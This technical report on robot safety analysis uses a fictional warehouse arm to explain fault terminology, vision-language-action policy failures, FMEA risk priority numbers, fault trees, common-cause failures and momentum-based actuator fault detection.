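# Safety analysis and failure prediction for autonomous robots: hardware faults and learned-policy failures

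## Robots, faults and learned policies

Safety analysis means working out, before a robot runs, how it could injure someone or damage something, and how likely that is. Failure prediction means trying to recognise a particular failure before it happens, while the robot is in use. Engineers developed most of the methods for both on machines that repeat programmed motions, where a dangerous movement usually means that a part has broken or a programmer has made a mistake. A growing number of robots now get their motions from neural networks trained on examples, and these robots can move dangerously even when every part works.

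This report uses a fictional warehouse robot as a recurring example, and the robot's numbers are illustrative. It is an arm on a wheeled base that picks boxes from a shelf and hands them to a worker. A neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into arm motions. The arm reaches 1 m, and the gripper moves at up to 0.5 m per second. A laser scanner at ankle height triggers a protective stop when someone steps within 80 cm of the base.

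Suppose the arm is reaching for a box while the worker rests a hand on the shelf beside it. In one accident, the shoulder encoder, which measures the joint's angle, has drifted and reads 4 degrees low. The joint controller turns the shoulder until the reading matches the target, so the joint ends up 4 degrees too far. At full stretch, this puts the gripper about 7 cm past its target (1 m times 0.07 radians), and it strikes the hand. In the other accident, the encoder and the rest of the hardware work correctly, but the worker is wearing brown gloves, which appeared in none of the training examples, and the network steers the gripper to a glove instead of the box.

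The two accidents would look the same to a bystander, and the joint log does not distinguish them either. In both, the measured angles closely follow the commanded angles. This happens in the drift case because the controller has only the faulty reading to go by, and in the glove case because the arm did move where it was commanded. The scanner triggered no stop in either case because the worker's feet stayed outside the 80 cm limit.

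### Fault, error, failure, hazard

The usual vocabulary for such events comes from computing. In 2004 Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, known or supposed, of an error. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, draws the relation as a chain with a name for each link:

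fault → (activation) → error → (propagation) → failure → (causation) → next fault → …

A fault can lie dormant for a long time. The drifted encoder has no effect while the robot is parked. Once the arm moves, the joint controller stores the wrong angle in memory, and this wrong value is the error. The error propagates through the controller's calculations into the motor commands and becomes a failure when the arm puts the gripper in the wrong place. The chain repeats at each level, because a component's failure is a fault in whatever contains or depends on that component. Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avizienis and colleagues, this is because redundancy may catch the wrong value (a second encoder on the same joint, for instance), or because the system may overwrite the value or never need it.

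The glove accident fits the same chain, though imperfectly. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the chain to learned models. Limits in the training data or network design leave an insufficiency in the trained model. A triggering condition in the input, here the brown glove, exposes the insufficiency and leads the model to produce an erroneous output. A safety-related failure follows if the checks after the model do not compensate and the output leads to an unsafe action.

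Under the 2004 definitions, an insufficiency is a fault introduced during development. Burton still separates it from hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the model. Established safety standards cover those faults, but their methods are poorly suited to a model that runs exactly as built and still gives a bad answer. Separate terms are also useful for robots, with "fault" used in the narrower sense of a defect in a part, such as a worn gear or an encoder that gives wrong readings. The robot in the glove accident has no such defect.

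"Correct service" is hard to define for a learned policy. An encoder should report the true angle, which anyone can check with a better instrument, but there is no such reference for a network that picks up boxes. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) observe that nobody defines the objectives directly in machine learning, since the system gets its task from data. The older definition can still accommodate this, because Avizienis and colleagues tie failure to what a system is for rather than to its written specification, which may be wrong. They also accept that people may disagree about whether a failure has occurred.

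Harm also depends on the robot's surroundings. A hazard is a state of the robot that can lead to harm in some surroundings. In both accidents, the hazard is a gripper moving at speed in a space where a hand may be. If nobody is at the shelf, the same swing knocks over a box without hurting anyone. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically identical in a retirement home and in a factory, yet present different hazards in each.

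### The layers of the robot

The same authors describe an autonomous system as a loop. The system senses its surroundings, forms a more abstract picture of them, decides on a course of action and acts, which changes what it senses next. In the warehouse robot, the loop runs through the layers below. The rates are illustrative.

| Layer | Takes in | Passes on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, joint rotation, reflected laser pulses | Images, joint angles, distances | Cameras 30 per second, encoders 1,000 |
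| Policy (the neural network) | Images, joint angles, written instruction | Target joint angles, gripper open or closed | 20 targets per second |
| Joint controller | Target and measured angles | Current commands for the motors | 1,000 per second |
| Drives (motors, gears, brakes) | Current commands | Torque, and so motion | Continuous |
| Safety controller | Scanner distances, emergency-stop button | Stop signal to the drives | 25 checks per second |

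The safety controller is outside the control loop. It reads the scanner directly and can stop the drives whatever the policy commands. Developers have begun to give learned models some of this work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model from Google DeepMind that can bring a robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close.

The policy sends very little information to the joint controller. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several current policies on a simulated arm, where they sent only seven joint positions and one gripper command, 15 times a second. A target that would crush a hand has the same format as a safe one, and a joint controller that only tracks targets will execute it just as accurately. Hardware errors can also affect the policy. It reads the joint angles, so a drifting encoder corrupts its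 input as well as the arm's motion.

In a conventional design, an engineer can inspect what the perception step passes to the decision step, such as a list of objects and their positions. Many learned policies merge the two steps in one network and produce no such list. Some newer ones output an intermediate result that people can read, such as a short text naming the next subtask or a path drawn on the image.

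### Learned policies and vision-language-action models

A policy is a rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network whose parameters are set by training. The most common training method is imitation. People operate the robot by remote control while a computer records the robot's observations and the operator's actions, and training adjusts the network until its output for each observation is close to what the operator did. The other method is trial and error, in which the robot makes its own attempts and training reinforces the actions that turned out well. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success or failure. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*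 that a shift too small for a person to notice may be enough to make a policy unreliable, and that mistakes compound because each one may put the robot in a situation less like those in its training data.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on robot data. Each demonstration in that data, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes it, holds the images, the sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the result as a probability distribution over actions:

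$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and $A_t$ for the upcoming actions. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters. They commonly pass the output of a vision-language model to a second network that generates the motion, as *CogACT2* (2026) does. In π0.7, a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, the language model has 4 billion parameters and the motion network has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

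Training stages use very different amounts of data. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data behind π0, an earlier model in the same line, at about 10,000 hours. A last stage then fits the model to a particular robot or task, and it can need very little data. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's on-device VLA typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. A few hundred demonstrations from one warehouse will not cover every glove the robot might encounter. The earlier training may fill the gap, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network whether it has.

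Benchmark results give some reason for doubt. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two well-known VLAs had success rates above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks, but fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

Most VLAs for robot arms output actions in short sequences called chunks. In Agia's notation, the policy predicts $h$ actions, the robot executes the first $k$ of them, and the policy then predicts again from a new observation. Chunks reduce the build-up of small prediction errors and let a slow network control a fast arm, but the robot can't respond to new observations while it executes those $k$ actions. If the warehouse policy predicts 16 targets and the arm executes 8 at 20 per second, a new observation affects the motion only every 0.4 seconds, and in that time the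 gripper can travel 20 cm. The next camera image would show the 7 cm overshoot in the drift accident, but the gripper can reach the hand first. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) varies the chunk length during the task to balance reactivity against consistency. It uses long chunks while the arm carries something and short ones when it handles an object closely.

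### Analysis, detection and prediction

Engineers can try to prevent either accident at design time by analyzing what could go wrong. For example, they can use simple trigonometry to calculate that drift in the shoulder encoder would cause a 7 cm error. This analysis applies to every robot of that design and leads to changes such as a second encoder or a lower speed near people, but it cannot identify which robot in the building has a drifting encoder today.

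Detection checks a single robot in operation for something already wrong. A program might compare the encoder reading with another measurement of the same joint and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than a degree. Prediction concerns failures that have not happened yet, and how far ahead it looks depends on the cause. A gear wears over months, so a warning can come weeks before the failure and still be useful. A learned policy may be a second or two from a mistake, and the warning has to leave time for the arm to stop.

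Papers on learned policies blur the distinction between failure detection and failure prediction. Agia defines failure detection with a function $f(\tau_t) \to \{\text{ok}, \text{failure}\}$, where $\tau_t$ is everything the robot has observed and done up to time $t$, and the output indicates whether the policy will fail if it continues to the end of the rollout. In ordinary language, this is prediction. The scoring is more lenient than the definition because an alarm at any step of a failed rollout counts as correct. Agia separately measures how early the alarm came, which matters at least as much to a person standing next to the arm.

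### Failing a task and causing harm

Under that definition, and in most research on learned policies, a robot fails when it does not complete the task, whether or not it causes harm. Luo and colleagues give the example of an arm instructed to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. If the arm moves the can to the plate but the bottle falls, a conventional benchmark still records a success, which they call an "unsafe success".

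*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts rollouts by whether the robot completed the task and whether it acted safely, which gives four outcomes. If the warehouse robot hands the worker a box without hurting anyone, that is a safe success. If it delivers the box but its gripper bruises a finger on the way, the success is unsafe. If the arm freezes halfway with the box still in its grip, that is a safe failure. If it drops the box on the worker's foot, the failure is unsafe.

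Learned policies often break safety rules while completing a task, at least in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two established benchmarks without changing the tasks. All fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop rollouts still broke a safety rule in 18 to 28% of them. In the kitchen tasks, policies broke at least one rule in 38 to 56% of successful rollouts. The simulated scenes contain no people, so these are not injury rates, and the rules include a strict 5 mm limit on moving a neighbouring object as well as a 200-newton limit on contact force. The results still show that a success rate is a poor guide to safe behaviour. One policy in the tabletop tests succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than an older one but was less safe.

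Counting violations alone favors policies that hardly move, because they break few rules. Luo and colleagues therefore use the share of rollouts that are both successful and safe as their main measure. *LEASH* (2026) counts any run that meets the criterion for harm as harm, even if the robot finished the job, and reports safe successes as a second figure.

The choice also affects any program that learns to give warnings from past rollouts. Suppose the gripper hits the gloved hand, the worker pulls it away, and the arm then picks up the box and delivers it. A task-completion label marks that rollout as a success, so a monitor trained on such labels learns not to warn when the same thing happens again.

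## Failure mode analysis and fault trees

Engineers have long had methods for anticipating accidents that begin with one faulty part, as the drift accident did. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part can fail and works forward to the consequences. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts with one unwanted event, such as an injury, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* traces FMEA to an American military procedure of 1949 and fault trees to a 1961 Bell Labs study of the Minuteman missile.

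Both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees were being applied to mobile robots by the 1990s. *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots* (Seward, Bradley and Margrave, 1994) reviews them for an excavator intended to dig trenches without a driver, on sites where nothing separated it from the workers. It concludes that an autonomous robot needs a combination of methods, because FMEA only finds accidents that arise from failures, and analysts must identify an accident before they can build a fault tree for it.

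### An FMEA for the arm

In failure mode analysis, the team starts with a list of parts and asks how each could fail. *Failing Gracefully*, a 2026 paper on simulating robot faults, gives a fair starting list of faults for an arm: a motor can shut down or slowly lose strength, a joint can come loose or lock in place, a sensor can become noisy or drift, and the gripper or power supply can fail.

One part can have several failure modes with very different effects. If the shoulder drive shuts down, the arm stops and somebody calls a technician, but if the drive feeds current to the motor without a command, the arm swings. The table below covers four dangerous failure modes of the warehouse robot. The ratings are illustrative.

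| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Current detection | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder encoder reads 4 degrees low | Encoder disc slips on its shaft | Gripper overshoots by 7 cm and may hit a hand | Occasional calibration | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Shoulder drive powers the motor without a command | Short circuit in the power electronics | Arm swings out of control | Current monitor in the drive | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
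| Brake grips too weakly | Worn lining | Arm keeps moving after a stop signal | Brake test at the start of each shift | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Scanner does not register a person | Dust on the window | No protective stop | Check with a test object every 100 hours | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |

S is the severity of the effect, from 1 (nobody notices) to 10 (serious injury without warning). O is how often the cause occurs. D is the detection rating, which is higher when the problem is harder to detect. A 10 means the team has almost no chance of noticing the problem in time.

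The encoder gets a detection score of 8 because its readings look normal. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a test arm for space robotics with this fault built in deliberately. Its software can shift a joint by a set amount while the reported angle stays the same. An arm with this fault may try to push a probe into the ground at a given point and never touch the surface.

### The risk priority number and its replacement

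The last column is the risk priority number, or RPN:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) explains that an FMEA can have hundreds of rows, so a team needs a way to choose where to spend its money, and traditionally it starts with the highest RPN. For the arm, that order is encoder drift, the blinded scanner, the worn brake and the drive fault.

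The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them can give the wrong priorities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplication only makes sense if it is. An MIT OpenCourseWare example has three events with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 3%. With severity ranks of 1, 2 and 4, the products are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.12, so the rarest event comes last. If the real harms are in the proportion 0, 1 and 7, which is the same order, the products are 0, 0.10 and 0.21, and the rarest event should come first.

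Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, list further defects of the risk priority number (RPN). Only 12% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible RPNs. An RPN of 120 can come from 24 different combinations of ratings. If the occurrence and detection ratings are both 8, a one-point disagreement about severity changes the RPN by 64. In 2005, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", though well documented and easy to apply.

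One fix is to add the ratings instead of multiplying them. The 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes this option for ratings on a logarithmic scale. If each step up the scale represents a tenfold increase, for example, adding the ratings is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as a risk estimate should. The sums run from 3 to 30 without gaps, but up to 75 combinations of ratings now share the same sum. Ciani and colleagues found no simple formula that fixed every defect without introducing another, and they thought the classical RPN was still suitable in many real cases.

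In 2019 the American and German automotive industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number (RPN), the product of the severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) ratings, with a lookup table. The table assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low action priority. Severity counts most and detection least. SAE International (2021) then added the method to its own FMEA standard, J1739. Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. A life-threatening failure with S = 10, O = 6 and D = 2 gets high priority, while a failure that customers would barely notice, with S = 2, O = 6 and D = 10, gets low priority.

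The table changes the order of the arm's failure modes. The worn brake, third by RPN, is now the only high priority. Encoder drift and the blinded scanner are medium, and the drive fault is low despite its severity of 10, because it is rare and the current monitor usually catches it. Under the handbook, the team must either act on a high priority or write down why the existing measures are enough. It does not have to do anything about a low priority, but Barsalou stresses that the table ranks actions and does not measure risk, so a low priority does not mean that the risk is low.

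Whether the new method saves work depends on which priorities a company acts on. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the method's table with a common rule of thumb, which is to act on any RPN of 100 or more. In the simulation, 5,141 cases required action under the rule, while 3,199 had a high priority in the table. A company that also acted on medium priorities would save nothing. Of those 3,199 high-priority combinations, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a company following the rule would have passed over them. The simulation used every rating about equally often, which a real FMEA won't, so these proportions do not carry over to any particular robot.

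After choosing which rows to address, the team can add prevention or detection measures. A second shoulder encoder might lower the detection rating from 8 to 2 and the priority from medium to low. The severity would stay at 8, because the injury to a hand would be just as bad if neither encoder detected the drift. Reducing severity requires a change to the design concept, such as a slower arm near people.

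### A fault tree for "arm strikes worker"

Each row of an FMEA covers one failure. That suits the encoder's failure, which can cause an injury by itself if nothing stops the arm, but a worn brake can cause injury only when the robot needs to stop. A fault tree handles such combinations. It has the unwanted event at the top and gates below that join its causes. An AND gate means the event above requires all the events below, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

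The fault tree for the arm assumes that a worker is standing within 80 cm of the base. The scanner has two channels, and either can trigger the stop. The failure figures are illustrative.

```
Arm strikes worker  (AND)
├─ Arm moves where it should not  (OR)
│  ├─ Drive fault                 0.00001 per hour
│  └─ Encoder fault               0.00002 per hour
└─ Protective stop fails  (OR)
   ├─ Both scanner channels fail  (AND)
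   │  ├─ Channel 1                0.001 per demand
   │  └─ Channel 2                0.001 per demand
   └─ Brake fails                 0.0001 per demand
```

The two main branches use different units. Drive and encoder faults can start an accident at any time, so they have a rate per hour. The scanner and the brake matter only when the robot needs them, so their failures have a probability per demand. That probability depends on how long a fault can go undetected. If a part fails silently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and is tested every $T$ hours, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly $\lambda T/2$. A scanner channel that fails at $2\times10^{-5}$ per hour and is tested every 100 hours has a probability of $10^{-3}$. A brake that fails slightly more often, at $2.5\times10^{-5}$ per hour, has a probability of only $10^{-4}$ because it is tested every eight hours.

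For two events A and B with small probabilities, the gates become simple arithmetic:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) \approx P(A) + P(B)$$

The product is correct only if A and B are independent. The sum is called the rare-event approximation. It double-counts the cases in which both events happen, so any error is an overestimate. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, it gives 0.7, while the correct value for independent events is 0.58. With the probabilities in the tree, the error is about one part in a million.

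Working up from the bottom:

$$\text{wrong motion: } 10^{-5} + 2\times10^{-5} = 3\times10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

$$\text{stop fails: } 10^{-3}\times10^{-3} + 10^{-4} = 1.01\times10^{-4} \text{ per demand}$$

$$\text{arm strikes worker: } 3\times10^{-5} \times 1.01\times10^{-4} \approx 3\times10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

A thousand such robots running day and night would produce one strike in about 38 years, if a worker were always in the way.

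Analysts list the tree's cut sets to find what to improve, because the total does not show this. A cut set is a combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event, and it is minimal if it contains no smaller cut set. The arm's tree has four minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Encoder fault, brake fails | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Drive fault, brake fails | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Encoder fault, both scanner channels fail | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
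| Drive fault, both scanner channels fail | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Failures involving the brake account for 99% of the total rate. On these figures, a second brake would cut the rate almost a hundredfold and a third scanner channel would be a waste of money, even though the scanner had the higher RPN.

### Shared causes

The scanner's failure probability looks so low in the table because the calculation squares the probability for one channel, which assumes that the two channels fail independently. But they share a window, and dust on it blocks both. They may also share a power supply and a software bug. Analysts call this common-cause failure, and MIT OpenCourseWare lists it and the habit of assuming independence among the main weaknesses of fault trees.

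The beta-factor model is the simplest correction. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures hits both channels at once. If $q$ is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $q = 10^{-3}$, this is $10^{-4} + 8.1\times10^{-7}$, or about $1.01\times10^{-4}$. The scanner is now a hundred times more likely to fail. Adding the brake gives a failure probability of $2.01\times10^{-4}$ for the stop and a rate of about $6\times10^{-9}$ per hour for the top event, twice the earlier figure. The rate only doubles because the brake already accounted for most of the stop's failure probability. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would rise by just a tenth, to $3.3\times10^{-9}$ per hour, so the result depends heavily on $\beta$, which most design teams have to guess. A third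 channel behind the same window would do little to reduce the probability of a shared failure.

Shared failures appear in field records. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day on which 96 robots practised manual tasks and logged 30 fault incidents. When the researchers grouped incidents that began within two minutes of each other, they counted 19 separate events. In one of them, a host computer ran out of memory, which stopped four robots.

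The risk is greater if the cause of the dangerous motion also disables the protection. Suppose that one drive fault in a hundred overheats the adjacent brake and ruins its grip. The rate of that single event is $10^{-5}\times 0.01 = 10^{-7}$ per hour, more than 30 times the total from the original tree. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a similar failure during a battery fire on a Boeing 787. Fans and ducts should have carried the smoke overboard, but the failing battery's low voltage led the power unit to shut down the ventilation.

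The tree also leaves out the drift accident as it happened, with the worker's feet outside the 80 cm zone and the scanner and brake both working. If a worker stands like that during one wrong motion in ten, the rate of strikes is $3\times10^{-6}$ per hour, a thousand times the figure at the top of the tree. An analyst can add a branch for this only after thinking of the case, and a list of broken parts does not help with that. An airliner landing in Warsaw had the same kind of problem. Its control logic allowed reverse thrust only when both main wheel struts carried enough weight and the wheels were spinning fast enough. The aircraft touched down on one side first and skidded on water, so the reversers stayed shut, as designed. The tree also omits the case where a learned policy steers a working robot arm into a hand, for much the same reason.

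### Dynamic fault trees

An ordinary fault tree ignores the order of events, which often matters. If the scanner fails before the drive does, the worker is unprotected, but if it fails after the robot has stopped, no harm follows. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Grimstad and Morozov, 2024) summarises the gates that dynamic fault trees add for such cases. A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to fail in a given sequence. A functional-dependency gate makes all dependent parts fail when a trigger event occurs, such as the loss of a power supply. A spare gate switches in a reserve part when the main one fails. The reserve can also fail while it waits, usually at a lower rate. For example, an encoder with a failure rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ per hour in use and a dormancy factor of 0.1 would fail at $2\times10^{-6}$ per hour in reserve.

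Adding and multiplying probabilities no longer solves such a tree, so analysts commonly turn it into a Markov chain, a model that lists every state the system can be in and the rate of moving from each to the next. The arm's five basic events allow at most 32 combinations of working and failed parts, but thirty events allow more than a billion, even without counting the order in which parts fail.

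*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies the method to automated driving. The upper level of the tree describes how failures of functional blocks combine into a system failure, and the lower level describes what makes each block fail. The tree is analysed by software called a probabilistic model checker, which can handle combinations of three or more failures, whereas most analyses under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, concentrate on one or two. The target for the guidance system was at most $10^{-8}$ residual hardware failures per hour.

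### Where failure rates come from

These calculations depend on the numbers at the bottom of the tree, which, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, come from historical data, simulation and expert judgement. New kinds of robot have little historical data. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes work with an automotive company on a robot arm that collects parts for assembly in a space it shares with people. The company's FMEAs relied on data and experience from earlier projects, but there was hardly any of either for this kind of collaborative robot.

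The classic field data come from rescue and military robots. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies and 15 models of ground robot, including those that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. An earlier thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors (the parts that move or act on things).

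Newer robots last longer, though the figures are hard to compare. *AutoInspect* (2024) reports that a walking inspection robot at the JET fusion reactor in Britain went 140 hours between interventions, excluding minor ones. The deployment lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, which implies six such interventions. The robot spent only 19.5 of those hours on its rounds, so there was one such intervention for about every three hours of work.

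The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had 9 hardware incidents (in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors) in 660 robot-hours of operation, or one every 73 robot-hours. With so few incidents, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 39 to 160 robot-hours, and the real uncertainty is larger because the nine incidents occurred on only six robots. Most of the fleet's incidents, 19 of 30, started with a computer or the network.

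None of these rates can be used directly in the fault tree, because they count everything that interrupted work, and the tree should include only faults that move the arm somewhere it should not go. The fleet's hardware rate is about $1.4\times10^{-2}$ per hour. To get the example's $3\times10^{-5}$ from that rate, an analyst would have to assume that about one hardware incident in 450 is dangerous in this way, and nine incidents are far too few to support that fraction.

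Failure rates also change with time, whereas the calculation above treats a part as equally likely to fail in any hour. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports that a game-playing robot made noticeably more hardware errors after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous running. Hardware caused 11 of its recorded failures, and perception or reasoning caused 9. Most of the hardware errors were small, such as an imprecise grip, but a constant rate estimated from the first few hours would have been too low for later ones.

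Errors in the inputs multiply as they move up the tree. If the wrong-motion rate and the stop's failure probability could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the top event's rate lies anywhere between about $3\times10^{-10}$ and $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour. Testing can't resolve this uncertainty, because a fleet would need about a billion hours without a strike to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3\times10^{-9}$ per hour. A drive with a claimed failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour needs only about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a manufacturer can accumulate with a few hundred units on test benches. It is therefore reasonable to follow the usual practice of measuring the failure rates of components and calculating the system's rate from them, but any mistake in the tree's structure carries into the result. For the 787's batteries, the prediction at certification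 was no fires within ten million flight hours, but two such events occurred in the first 52,000.

### A published fault tree for a self-driving car

Robot makers rarely publish fault trees with numbers. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) presents one for the software that controls the steering and speed of an autonomous Renault Mégane. One of the two hazards is that the car does not keep to the speed limit or the planned path. The tree has seven basic events with probabilities from $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$, which the team took from test results under normal conditions. The most likely event is that the car exceeds the road's limit or its planned speed ($2\times10^{-3}$). The probability that it is off its planned path is $10^{-3}$.

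The published figures have no unit of exposure. They could be per hour, per trip or per check, so a reader cannot compare them with a limit such as $10^{-8}$ per hour. Unlike the events in the arm's tree, an event such as excessive speed is a symptom, which might come from a bad sensor, a weak brake or a software error. This suited the team's purpose, because a computer in the car can check for a symptom while the car is driving.

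The team converted the fault tree into a program that runs in the car and works through the same gates. At an OR gate, it checks the events in order and reports the hazard as soon as one is true. At an AND gate, it stops as soon as one is false. The probabilities only determine the order, with the most likely event first under an OR gate and the least likely first under an AND gate, so their missing unit does not matter here.

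The first version of the program raised many false alarms about speed because the car briefly exceeded its new planned speed whenever it decided to slow down for a bend or an obstacle. The engineers had to choose how long the program should tolerate excess speed, since a longer wait would also delay the alarm for a real fault. They then introduced faults on purpose, first one at a time in 47 tests and then several together in 33. In the results from the real car, the program identified the right event in 94% of fault cases on average and raised a false alarm in 2% of normal ones. Average detection times were between 0.1 and 0.15 seconds. When the team forced a constant steering command that took the car off its path, the emergency brake stopped it 1.07 seconds after detection. But if several events occur at once, the program identifies only the first one it checks.

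## Detecting actuator and sensor faults during operation

A fault detector is a program that monitors a single robot's hardware while the robot works, whereas failure mode analysis and fault trees apply to a whole design.

The difference between a joint's target angle and its measured angle is a poor signal for detecting faults, because the joint controller works to remove that difference. If a motor loses a tenth of its torque, the controller commands more and the arm stays close to its path. Garcia, Salguero and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems*, give this masking effect as the reason to look for other signals.

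One solution is to install a second instrument and compare the two. Early robots carried spare motors and sensors, but these added cost and complexity, as Quamar and Nasir (2024) note in *Review on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Scheme for Robotic Manipulators*. Analytical redundancy replaces the second instrument with a calculation. A model of the healthy robot takes in the motor commands and predicts what the sensors should read. The residual is the difference between the reading $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$:

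$$r = y - \hat{y}$$

Model error and noise make the residual nonzero even when the robot is healthy, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold.

### The momentum observer

For motor faults, the useful quantity to compare is torque. De Luca and Mattone (2005), in *An Identification Scheme for Robot Actuator Faults*, write the equation of motion of an arm as

$$M(q)\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + g(q) + F_v\dot q + F_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot q) = u - u_f$$

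$q$ stands for the joint angles, and the dots mark speed and acceleration. $M$ is the arm's inertia, which changes with its posture. $c$ covers the centrifugal and Coriolis torques that moving joints exert on one another, and $g$ is the gravity torque. The two $F$ terms are friction, one growing with speed and the other constant. On the right, $u$ is the commanded torque and $u_f$ is the fault torque, the part of the command that the motor fails to deliver. A dead motor has $u_f = u$, and one that has lost 10% of its torque has $u_f = 0.1u$. A motor that pushes without a command has a negative $u_f$.

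A program could solve this equation for $u_f$ if it knew every other term, but few arms measure the acceleration $\ddot q$. Calculating it from the encoder readings means differentiating twice, which magnifies noise. As an illustration, suppose the shoulder encoder's readings jitter by 0.0002 degrees, the controller takes 1,000 readings a second, and the arm's inertia about the shoulder is 3 kg·m². The jitter alone would then produce a false torque of about 26 N·m.

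De Luca and Mattone (2003), in *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta*, removed the need for acceleration by tracking the arm's generalized momentum, which depends only on angles and speeds:

$$p = M(q)\dot q$$

The derivation takes three steps. Differentiating $p$ gives $\dot p = M\ddot q + \dot M\dot q$. The equation of motion supplies $M\ddot q$, and collecting all the terms that the program can calculate from angles and speeds into one vector $\alpha$ gives

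$$\dot p = u - u_f - \alpha(q,\dot q), \qquad \alpha = c + g + F_v\dot q + F_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot q) - \dot M\dot q$$

The next step defines the residual. For an arm that starts at rest, it is

$$r = K\left[\int_0^t (u - \alpha - r)\,ds - p\right]$$

Without the $r$ term, the integral would be the momentum that a healthy arm should have gained from its commands, and subtracting the measured momentum would give the shortfall. Including $r$ in the integral makes old errors fade. The engineer chooses the gain $K$ separately for each joint.

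Finally, differentiating $r$ and substituting the expression for $\dot p$ cancels both $u$ and $\alpha$:

$$\dot r = K(u - \alpha - r - \dot p) = K(u_f - r)$$

The program never measures $u_f$, yet its output moves toward $u_f$ at a speed set by $K$, much as a thermometer approaches the temperature of the water around it. Engineers call this a first-order filter. If the fault torque jumps from zero to a constant value, the residual is

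$$r(t) = u_f\left(1 - e^{-Kt}\right)$$

### Delay, noise and the gain

Suppose a short circuit makes the warehouse robot's shoulder drive add 10 N·m that nobody commanded. The gain is 50 per second, and the detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual, whatever its sign, exceeds 4 N·m. All these numbers are illustrative. The alarm comes after

$$t = -\frac{1}{K}\ln\left(1 - \frac{4}{10}\right) \approx 0.010 \text{ seconds}$$

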